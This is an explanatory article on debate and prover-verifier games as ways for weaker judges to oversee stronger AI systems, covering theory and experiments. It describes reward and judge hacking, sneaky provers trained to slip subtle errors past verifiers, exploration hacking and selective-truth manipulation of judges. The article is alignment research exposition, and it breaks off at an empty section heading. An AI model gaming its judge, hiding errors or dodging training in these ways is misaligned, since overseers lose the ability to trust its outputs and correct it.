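# Can AI systems be trained to debate or prove their answers well enough for people to oversee them?

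## What debate and prover-verifier training are, and what it would mean for them to work

Debate and prover-verifier games are methods for training AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. In debate, one system gives an answer, another attacks it, and a judge (a person or a weaker model) decides how to split the reward between them. In a prover-verifier game, one model, the prover, learns to write correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, can tell apart from wrong ones. Both methods belong to research on scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker overseer can give accurate feedback to a stronger AI system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied prover-verifier games to large language models at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility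 of LLM outputs*.

### Learning what the judge approves

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), it comes from another model. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that compares the answer with a known correct one or runs the model's code against tests. A report on public policy or a plan for a scientific experiment has no answer key, so people or another model must score it.

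The training algorithm gets information about whether an answer is correct only through the judge's score. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school mathematics with judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. With one judge, about six times the size of the model in training, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% over 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang instead rewarded the same model for correct answers, it ended at 32%. The model therefore had little room to improve under this training method, but the drop to 25% occurred when the judge supplied the reward.

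One of the accepted answers, from a larger model with a larger judge, contained an ordinary addition error. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. Winning approval through a judge's errors is called judge hacking, a form of reward hacking. It requires no intention to deceive, because training reinforces any wrong answer the judge accepts.

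The judge may well be weaker than the model it scores. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect developers to use one generation of models to judge the next, and human judges will face the same problem if AI systems surpass them.

### One step of debate training

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, gives a concrete version of the debate game. A single step runs as follows:

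1. The proposer receives a competition-style mathematics problem, reasons in private, and writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the whole exchange and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times independently, and the proposer's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour. The critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
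4. The training algorithm updates the model, making solutions and critiques that earned high rewards more likely. The judge does not change.

The same model plays both roles under different prompts, which is called self-play. The reward doesn't depend on the correct answer, which the researchers use only to measure the results.

Suppose the proposer gives the wrong sum, 31. Without a critic, a careless judge might give it six votes out of eight. A critic that writes out 5 + 8 + 28 = 41 might reduce that to one, so the proposer's reward would be 0.125 and the critic's 0.875. Over many such steps, the proposer should make fewer mistakes that the critic can expose. But the critic's reward also rises when it persuades the judge that a correct solution is wrong, and the reward rule doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

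The rules vary between studies, and some add a rebuttal by the proposer. In the 2018 design, both debaters state an answer and then take turns arguing. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can agree with the proposer if it finds the answer correct, so both can win.

Researchers usually test whether the opponent contributes anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and no one replies. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary human feedback. The consultant in that version has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy, where the consultant argues for its own solution. This version is harder for debate to beat, because the consultant never has to defend an answer it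 would not have proposed.

### One round of a prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues start with math problems whose answers they know, and divide the problems into two halves so that the prover and verifier never train on the same one. Each round of training has two phases.

In the verifier's phase, earlier versions of the prover supply solutions, half of them correct and half incorrect. The verifier learns from the answer key to score the correct ones higher. In the prover's phase, the verifier stays fixed, and each problem comes with an instruction to be "helpful" or "sneaky". The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with a correct solution if it was told to be helpful and an incorrect one if it was told to be sneaky. One model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles here too.

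The reward rule that worked best starts with the verifier's score for a solution and subtracts the average for the batch. A helpful solution that scores 0.8 above average gets a reward of 0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. For a sneaky solution, the signs are reversed. Any solution at or below the average gets −1 whether or not it is correct, which pushes the prover in both roles to convince the verifier first. The next round starts with a fresh verifier, whose training examples now include the latest sneaky solutions, so it can learn to catch the tricks that fooled the previous one.

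The verifier reads one solution at a time, with no opponent to point out flaws. The adversary contributes earlier, by producing training material. Checking is therefore simple after training, but the method as Kirchner and colleagues ran it depends on an answer key, which the debate game does not need.

### Why training matters

Both methods change the model during training. Irving and colleagues note that a model trained by debate can answer questions without debating when someone uses it. Having already trained models argue is different, though it often goes by the same name. In one popular technique, several models discuss a question and settle it by majority vote, with no judge and no reward. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a prover and a verifier that question each other, with their weights frozen, to decide which answers to trust.

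Such exchanges may be useful, but they offer limited evidence about training, because a finished model that argues on request has not spent thousands of steps being rewarded for whatever persuades a particular judge. Some researchers therefore partly approximate training with best-of-N, which means sampling N outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest. The research group Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), uses it as a substitute for training that takes less compute, and acknowledges that it treats each question separately. It would miss a trick that a trained model learns on one question and uses on all the others.

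### Completeness, soundness and equilibrium

Researchers borrow their standards for a good protocol from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies how a limited verifier can question a powerful prover it does not trust. A protocol is complete if an honest party can get a true claim accepted, and sound if no strategy can get a false claim accepted except rarely. It needs both properties, because a judge could achieve completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim.

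*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines strict versions of completeness and soundness for a verifier that gives each solution a score between 0 and 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 whenever the prover's answer is correct. Soundness requires a score of 0 for every possible solution with a wrong answer. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness also requires the prover to always be correct. Kim and Lee drop this requirement because a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable solutions to the rest.

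Language models meet neither standard exactly. As *Trust but Verify* explains, a model verifier working near the limit of its competence may reject a good argument, which breaks completeness, or miss a flaw, which breaks soundness. Experiments therefore test approximations, such as how often a verifier accepts wrong solutions from a prover that has had limited training to fool it.

A game is in equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Kirchner and colleagues prove, for idealised provers and a verifier that moves first, that an equilibrium of their game exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The proof doesn't guarantee that training real networks will reach an equilibrium. For debate, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) requires that both debaters be honest at equilibrium and that debaters with realistic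 computing power be able to reach it.

### The acceptance gap

A useful first measure of whether a judge's verdicts are good enough to train on is the acceptance gap, the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Suppose the proposer gets a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 when the judge rejects it. If the judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the proposer gets an average reward of 0.7 for a correct answer and 0.4 for a wrong one, a difference of 0.3. A more lenient judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones creates the same incentive.

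Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what follows under a common training algorithm. Writing *J* for the gap and *p* for the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, they derive

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of *J* settles the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out; at zero the model drifts; below zero, wrong answers take over. A small positive gap slows learning without changing where it ends. When the researchers trained a model to write Python code and corrupted its rewards at random, accuracy did change direction at a gap of about zero.

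Real judges do not err at random, and their gap can shrink as the model adapts. By a rough calculation from Wang's figures for the model whose accuracy fell to 25%, a threshold that passed 80% of correct answers at the start of training also passed about 27% of wrong ones, a gap of 0.53. Late in training, the same threshold passed 86% of wrong answers, so the gap was at most 0.14, even if every correct answer passed. An average can also conceal problems on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training runs with imperfect tests in which overall performance held up, although close to half of the reward given in error went to solutions with real bugs.

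In the formula, a rise in the rate of wrongful rejection narrows the gap as much as an equal rise in the rate of wrongful acceptance. But Elasky and colleagues consider wrongful acceptance worse, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. Their view seems the better guide once a model can find the kind of wrong answer its judge tends to accept and produce more of it.

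### Four meanings of success

Studies of these methods report success in at least four senses, and a good result in one does not guarantee the others.

Many studies measure the judge's accuracy, or how often its verdict is right. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after they trained debaters to win. Their debaters argued for assigned answers, so the result doesn't show whether debate improves a model's own answers.

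The accuracy of the trained model's answers is closer to what a developer wants than the judge's accuracy is, so Arcadia Alignment treats it as the main measure. The two measures can diverge. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of the proposer's answers are correct, the judge's verdict is right 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss. But the proposer still earns 0.2 more reward on average for a correct answer than for a wrong one, so its answers may keep improving.

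To work, a method must also resist judge hacking over long training. Without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy has peaked and stop there, so a method whose accuracy peaks high and then collapses would be of little use. Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth during training, and found that the match held up much longer with a critic than without one.

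The last sense is honesty on questions nobody can check. This is the purpose of the training, but no experiment can score it directly, so Buhl and colleagues offer an argument instead. A developer would have to show that training came close to equilibrium, that a model at equilibrium rarely errs, that continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. The argument assumes, among other things, that the model does not engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. Even honesty about the disputed claim may be too narrow a goal. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can make only true statements, help the judge reach the right verdict, and still influence the judge in other ways by choosing which truths to mention.

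Irving and colleagues, and later Buhl and colleagues, hope that a well-designed debate will make honesty the winning strategy, while Kirchner and colleagues put more weight on making answers easy to check. Others, including Arcadia Alignment, which itself works on debate, worry that models will become convincing faster than they become accurate. Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic says.

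## The case that debate favours true answers

Supporters of debate expect true answers to win because they think a false claim is easier to attack than to defend. The central premise of Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal is that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A lie here means any false claim a debater argues for, whether or not the debater intends to deceive. They treat the premise as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges but not others.

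### What follows if the premise holds

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so even a modest advantage for the true answer can lead both players to learn to defend it. Suppose two equally able debaters can each defend either the true answer or a false one. The true answer wins 80% of the time when they differ, and each debater wins half the time when they make the same choice. Against an honest opponent, a debater then wins 50% of the time by being honest and 20% by lying. Against a lying opponent, it wins 80% of the time by being honest and 50% by lying. Honesty wins more often in both cases, so the only equilibrium is for both debaters to be honest.

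The conclusion would be the same if the true answer won 51% of the time, though the training signal would be weaker. If the true answer won 40% of the time, the same reasoning implies that training would push both debaters towards lying.

Debaters in the 2018 game don't have to defend falsehoods. They may even give the same answer and compete to support it best. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in a single argument, whereas human debating competitions penalise a team for leaving any of its opponent's points unanswered. Under the proposal, the judge also votes automatically against a debater caught in a lie, so a debater with nine sound points could lose the whole debate over one false one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that this rule, combined with the premise, implies that optimal debaters never lie.

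Irving and colleagues also hope that self-play can bring real models close to the equilibrium, as it did for programs that play Go and chess. They further hope that debaters at equilibrium will be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures. This matters because developers are less likely to adopt a method that weakens their models.

### Why a false claim should be hard to defend

A false claim has to be consistent with related facts, and an opponent can choose which of those facts to raise. Irving and colleagues built a website where people could debate whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge couldn't see the photograph, and each debater could reveal one pixel. In their illustration, the honest debater says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the other debater replies that the green is a blade of grass. But grass would also show green at the top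 or bottom of the rectangle, so the dishonest debater has to explain why there is none there. Eventually the dispute comes down to one pixel, which the honest debater reveals. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games, but they left formal experiments for later.

The debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. In another of their examples, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. They never discuss beaches or weather. If both debaters are strong, each picks the line of argument that gives it the best chance, so the outcome of one line is evidence about all the others. Similarly, a novice can watch one game between two Go professionals and count the score to learn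 which is probably better.

The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. This network then judged debates between two programs that could see the whole image. The programs committed to different digits, one of them correct, and took turns revealing six pixels in all. The honest program won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels instead of six, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest program won 85.2% of debates.

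When the dishonest program did not have to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The programs were not trained and chose their moves by searching ahead. The experiment gave early support to the premise, but only in a game where the programs could play almost optimally and could not fake a pixel.

Kenton and colleagues on Google DeepMind's debate team think that, as AI systems improve, debate is more likely to keep preventing reward hacking than alternatives such as updating the reward model during training. Their reason is that debate uses the model being trained to help the judge, so the critic becomes more capable as the proposer does.

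### Finding one wrong step among 1,024

The theoretical case starts with a method for settling a long dispute by checking only a small part of it. Suppose a proposer says it has added up 1,024 invoices, and a critic says the total is £100 too high. The judge has time to check only one addition.

1. The proposer states its running total after invoice 512.
2. The critic, which has done the sum itself, picks the half to dispute. If the proposer's total at invoice 512 is correct, the error must come later, so the critic picks the second half. If that total is wrong, the critic picks the first half.
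3. The proposer states its running total at the middle of the disputed half, and the critic picks again. The disputed stretch shrinks from 512 invoices to 256, then 128, and so on.
4. After ten rounds, one invoice remains. The judge adds it to the proposer's previous running total and compares the result with the next one.

If the proposer slipped in the extra £100 at invoice 715, the critic would choose invoices 513 to 1,024, then 513 to 768, then 641 to 768, and so on until only invoice 715 was left.

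An honest proposer wins this game whatever the critic does, because every addition it reports is correct. A proposer that reports a false total must make a wrong addition somewhere. Wherever it does, an honest critic can find an error by always choosing a stretch where the proposer's running total is right at the start and wrong at the end. When the stretch contains one invoice, the addition for that invoice must be wrong, so the critic wins.

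The same procedure works for any deterministic computation, where each state determines the next. The full contents of the computer's memory at a given moment take the place of the running total. In Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers, the proposer states how many primes there are in a range and in each half of it. The critic picks a half, and the process repeats until a single number remains. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then checks whether that number is prime.

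### From ten rounds to PSPACE

Each extra round doubles the length of computation that the judge can settle. Twenty rounds cover about a million steps, and 100 rounds cover 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. This doubling connects debate to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Polynomial means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

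The argument from the invoice example to PSPACE has three steps:

- A computer with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many possible states. It can't return to an earlier state without looping forever, so any computation that finishes takes at most exponentially many steps.
- Halving an exponential number of steps down to one takes only polynomially many rounds. For 2¹⁰⁰ steps, it takes 100.
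- Each midpoint that the proposer states is a snapshot of polynomial size. The judge reads polynomially many of them and checks one step, so its total work is polynomial too.

Irving and colleagues' own proof uses logical formulas, in which ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". They model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, which reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and then accepts or rejects.

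| Statements before the verdict | Condition for accepting | Complexity class | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) | P | Supervised learning |
| One | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

In the second row, a single system offers an answer that the judge can check directly. In the third, the proposer wins only if it can find a statement *x* that survives every reply *y*. A standard result in complexity theory is that any PSPACE problem can be written as a formula like the one in the last row, with the two symbols alternating. If both sides play optimally, the proposer wins exactly when the formula is true. This gives the theorem that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time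 judge with which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer.

The researchers call this an analogy and do not expect trainable models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take it to suggest that the supervisor's abilities need not limit what a model can learn to do honestly.

The judge needs two debaters when some steps of the computation consist of asking a person for a judgment. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have known that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true result in PSPACE, but the proof requires a full mathematical description of the computation. It fails here because the person is an "oracle", a black box that anyone can question but no one can write down as a formula. Debate still works because the judge can put the one disputed question to the person.

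Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, accept this history but show that a single prover is sometimes enough, for example when changing a small fraction of the human judgments would not change the final answer. They see this as a way to avoid assumptions of debate that they consider doubtful, including that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

### Debaters with realistic computing power

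The critic in the invoice example only has to add up the invoices. But in a debate about a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, an honest debater would need to know the computer's state after 2⁹⁹ steps, which no real machine could work out by running the computation. This is possible in the 2018 theorem because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. A protocol could therefore look sound on paper even though an honest language model would have to search through every possible solution to win.

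*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first posted in 2023) removed the need for an honest debater with unlimited computing power. In a "doubly-efficient" debate, both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts in a realistic amount of time. The honest debater must be more likely to win even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

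Their main protocol for consistent human judgments uses cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of a debater and look up selected parts of the transcript. The proposer writes out every step of its work. The critic points to one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step against the earlier ones it depends on. If the step is correct, the proposer wins.

Suppose the original computation takes *T* steps, some of which ask for a human judgment, and each question to a human has length *l*. The theorem then guarantees that:

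- the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than the work of solving the problem without having to convince anyone;
- the judge's own work grows in proportion to *l* log *T*;
- the number of questions put to humans stays constant, however large *T* becomes.

For a legal contract, this would mean that a human rater reads only a few sentences, however long the contract is. During training, the debaters would use their own predictions of what people would say, so only the judge's questions would take up human time.

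The theorem also covers cases where the proposer comes up with its own solution, such as a plan, and argues for it at length. It applies whenever people could have verified the argument by reading all of it with great care. The 2024 result therefore covers fewer problems than the 2018 one, which applies to PSPACE and so includes computations far too long for anyone to write down. But someone could conceivably build the honest debaters in the 2024 result.

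#### When human judgments vary

The 2018 halving procedure could not handle chance, including the variation in answers when people disagree. For example, a dishonest proposer could claim that a fair coin landed heads ten times in a row. Each result is plausible by itself, so a judge who checks only one will find nothing wrong, even though the chance of the whole run is 1 in 1,024. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

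Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve it by taking control of the coin away from the proposer. At each step, the proposer states the probability of a result, such as a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in a particular study. The proposer and critic each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. This number determines the result according to the stated probability, and it is properly random as long as one of the two supplied numbers is. If the critic thinks the stated probability is wrong, it stops the debate, and the judge asks a sample of people. The proposer wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw.

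This version needs the final outcome to be stable when individual judgments shift a little. A number *K* measures this stability. If no human answer changes in probability by more than ε, the probability of the final outcome changes by less than *K*ε. An average over many people's answers is stable in this sense, but an outcome that depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even is not, because changing one answer reverses it.

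With such a protocol, a proposer with a true claim can win at least 60% of the time, and one with a false claim wins at most 40% of the time against an honest critic. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. The number of questions humans must answer grows with *K*², so debate saves effort only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

The proof requires only that the number of questions stay fixed as *T* grows, and that fixed number can be very large. For *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge take 192 × 150² × ln 100 samples, or about 20 million human answers, to settle one disputed step. Running this protocol with people would require much smaller constants.

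### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define a measure of the judge's effort called Debate Query Complexity. It is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, across the input and the transcript, to be sure of the right verdict under optimal play. The transcript itself can be any length.

They represent a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose output is wrong. With 1,024 gates, the judge reads:

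- 10 bits to learn which gate the critic has named, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024;
- 1 bit for the output that the proposer gave for that gate;
- 2 bits for the gate's inputs.

The judge reads 13 bits in total. In general, for a circuit with *s* gates, the judge has to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, so doubling the number of gates adds one bit to that maximum.

The same method can shorten the judge's work in other debates. If a judge would normally read a long transcript and run a polynomial-time check on it, the proposer can write out that check as well, and the critic can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed piece of advice for each input length. They also show that the judge can't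 read much less than this. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, and choosing at random what to read barely helps.

The researchers say that an input of a million bits would require only about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That is close to the minimum, since log₂ of a million is about 20. Their upper bound also depends on the size of the circuit that checks the debate. If that circuit had a trillion gates, the square of the input length, the bound would still be only 43 bits.

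However, a bit is an odd measure of human effort. Reading the output of a logic gate takes a moment, while deciding the one bit that records whether a contract clause is fair could take a lawyer an afternoon. The result also again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, since the critic must be able to find the faulty gate. The researchers list realistic debaters, questions of human value and tests with language models among their open problems.

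### What the theorems assume

All of these results assume that the honest side plays the right strategy. Like the equilibrium proof for prover-verifier games, they don't guarantee that training will find it. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins. The debaters also need to be evenly matched, because a much stronger proposer might tell lies that its critic can't refute. Self-play helps with this. In later comments, Irving has argued that the critic should also have access to the proposer's reasoning or to the material it worked from, so that both have the same information.

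The judge must be reliable on each small step, not just on average, because the debaters decide which step the judge will see. Suppose the judge in the invoice example would check 1,023 additions correctly but always misread invoice 715. A proposer that knew this would put its £100 error there. An honest critic would lead the judge to the error, and the judge would still approve it. The theorem for varying human judgments allows for disagreement among raters, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgment is wrong on some set of questions.

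Irving and colleagues give two reasons to expect such errors. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, which is called belief bias. A judge might also have to rule on one inference in a proof thousands of pages long without knowing what most of the words mean. Irving describes debate as a faster way of evaluating a very large computation made up of human judgments. If people are systematically biased, the full computation could give a bad answer, and a debate that reproduced it perfectly would give the same one. Buhl and colleagues therefore list good human input among the assumptions of their safety case.

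Finally, the claim must break down into smaller claims that the debaters can assess. Irving and colleagues note that many judgments combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. One debater can summarise all the evidence and the other can attack part of the summary, which works well if the pieces of evidence simply add together. They are less sure that it works when evidence combines in other ways. Even when a claim breaks down, the opposing debater may be unable to find the faulty part, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

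The most recent theoretical work, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), makes this last assumption more precise. It considers claims that can be broken into supporting claims in a stable way, so that small errors in the supporting claims do not overturn the conclusion. For these claims, it proves that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. An earlier design, prover-estimator debate, could handle the same class of problems, but it guaranteed honesty only on average across questions, and the critic's winning strategy could depend on what the proposer did. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on these problems. To extend debate to less stable claims, researchers would have to assume something about how people reach their judgments.

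## The case for training AI to give answers a weaker checker can verify

Debate relies on an opponent to expose false claims. Supporters of prover-verifier games would rather train a model to write its answers in a form that a limited checker can test for itself. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced these games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They understood Irving and colleagues to expect that the contest between debaters would make a system robust, whereas their own aim was to use a game to discover reliable forms of proof.

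Some claims have a very simple proof of this kind. Suppose a model says that 8,051 is not prime. Finding that out takes a search, but if the model adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone can confirm the claim with one multiplication. The checker doesn't have to trust the model or hear from a critic, because no prover, however persuasive, could supply two such factors if the number were prime.

### From interactive proofs to trained provers

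Many claims have no short proof like this, but a checker can sometimes still verify them by asking the prover questions it can't predict. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this method, called an interactive proof, in 1985. In a common textbook example, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look the same to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. She can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

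Computer scientists design such protocols by hand. Anil and colleagues asked whether two neural networks could learn one by playing a game. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers yes. They therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

In one experiment, a verifier had to decide whether an image of 10 by 10 squares contained a plus sign of a certain colour, but it could examine only part of the image. The prover saw the whole image and learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no such plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

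A verifier can score well in training by recognising some pattern in the prover's messages instead of checking the evidence. To rule this out, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and went on training the prover to fool it. They also searched directly for messages the verifier would accept. The verifier resisted both attacks almost perfectly. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always cooperated, accepted every false claim.

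### Why the verifier should commit first

The outcome of the game depends on which player has to fix its strategy first, because the other can then adapt to it. Anil and colleagues analyzed eight possible orders, which fall into four groups.

| Order | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The verifier commits first, before seeing the problem | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Both commit at the same time, before seeing the problem | A complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
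| The prover commits first, then the verifier, and both see the problem last | The prover sends messages that contain no information |
| The verifier sees the problem before committing | The verifier can adopt the rule "always give this answer", so no method of checking develops |

The third row is the least obvious. In Anil and colleagues' game, the prover's loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". Suppose half of all claims are true. If the prover commits to sending real proofs whenever they exist, the verifier might adapt by assigning 99% to true claims and 1% to false ones. The prover's average loss is then about 2.3. If the prover commits to sending the same meaningless message every time, the verifier can do no better than assign 50% to every claim, and the prover's loss is 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this outcome "flood-the-zone", after the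 propaganda tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people give up on finding the truth.

A verifier that commits first is like an examiner who has to publish the marking scheme before the exam. Students will look for loopholes, so the examiner should publish a scheme that has none. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. The proof by Kirchner and colleagues concerns this kind of equilibrium, and their training loop approximates it by holding the verifier fixed while the prover searches for weaknesses. The approximation is imperfect because the verifier is trained on past attacks and can't account for the next one in advance.

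### Five rounds of training at OpenAI

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues extended the game from toy problems to written solutions in grade-school mathematics. Their prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training used only about a thousandth as much computing power. The paper gives solutions to one problem from different points in training. In the problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya. Aliya is 3, so the father is 45.

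1. The small verifier trains on the prover's first solutions, some of which contain ordinary mistakes.
2. In its helpful role, the prover spells out that Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9 and her father is 5 × 9 = 45. In its sneaky role, it writes nearly the same text but gives 5 × 9 as 36.
3. The next round's verifier learns to reject this trick.
4. The sneaky prover has to find another. In the third round, it worked out Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first uses the wrong number from the question.
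5. The rounds continue until the sneaky prover can no longer find wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

The sneaky solutions became subtler during training. When the researchers had GPT-4 grade short portions of them, it rated the average portion sounder in later rounds, but the worst portion still contained an obvious flaw.

The method worked only for some sizes of verifier. Results were similar for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool in later rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings might explain both failures. If the lower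 limit is real, though, it would also apply to people once the prover was far enough ahead of them.

The reward rule also affected training. The researchers tried an alternative that gave the prover the verifier's score only when the solution suited the prover's role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong solutions but was slower to make them convincing. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

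### Results for accuracy and for human raters

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover only to get the right answer. It became much more accurate, but it began solving each question in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. Paid raters had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions from a less heavily trained model. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

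Prover-verifier training avoided this. Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and raters judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and its accuracy had improved about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Raters also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, although this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

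No human took part in the training, so the improvement for raters came entirely from writing for a small model. This is the best evidence so far that a weak model can stand in for a person, but another experiment by Kirchner and colleagues suggests that this won't always work. They dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover for high scores from the verifier, retraining the verifier after each round. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but raters got no better at judging the solutions. This result also comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

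Kirchner and colleagues also tested the verifiers against new attackers trained only to deceive them. After the first round, no attacker fooled the larger verifier, which had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kinds of attack still worked on the smaller verifier, which had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, until the fourth round. The researchers don't take this as proof of soundness, since they tried only a few of the possible attacks.

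These 2024 results are on easy problems and depended on known correct answers. The researchers hope that a model that learns to write checkable solutions on questions with known answers will keep doing so on questions without them, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

### The legibility tax

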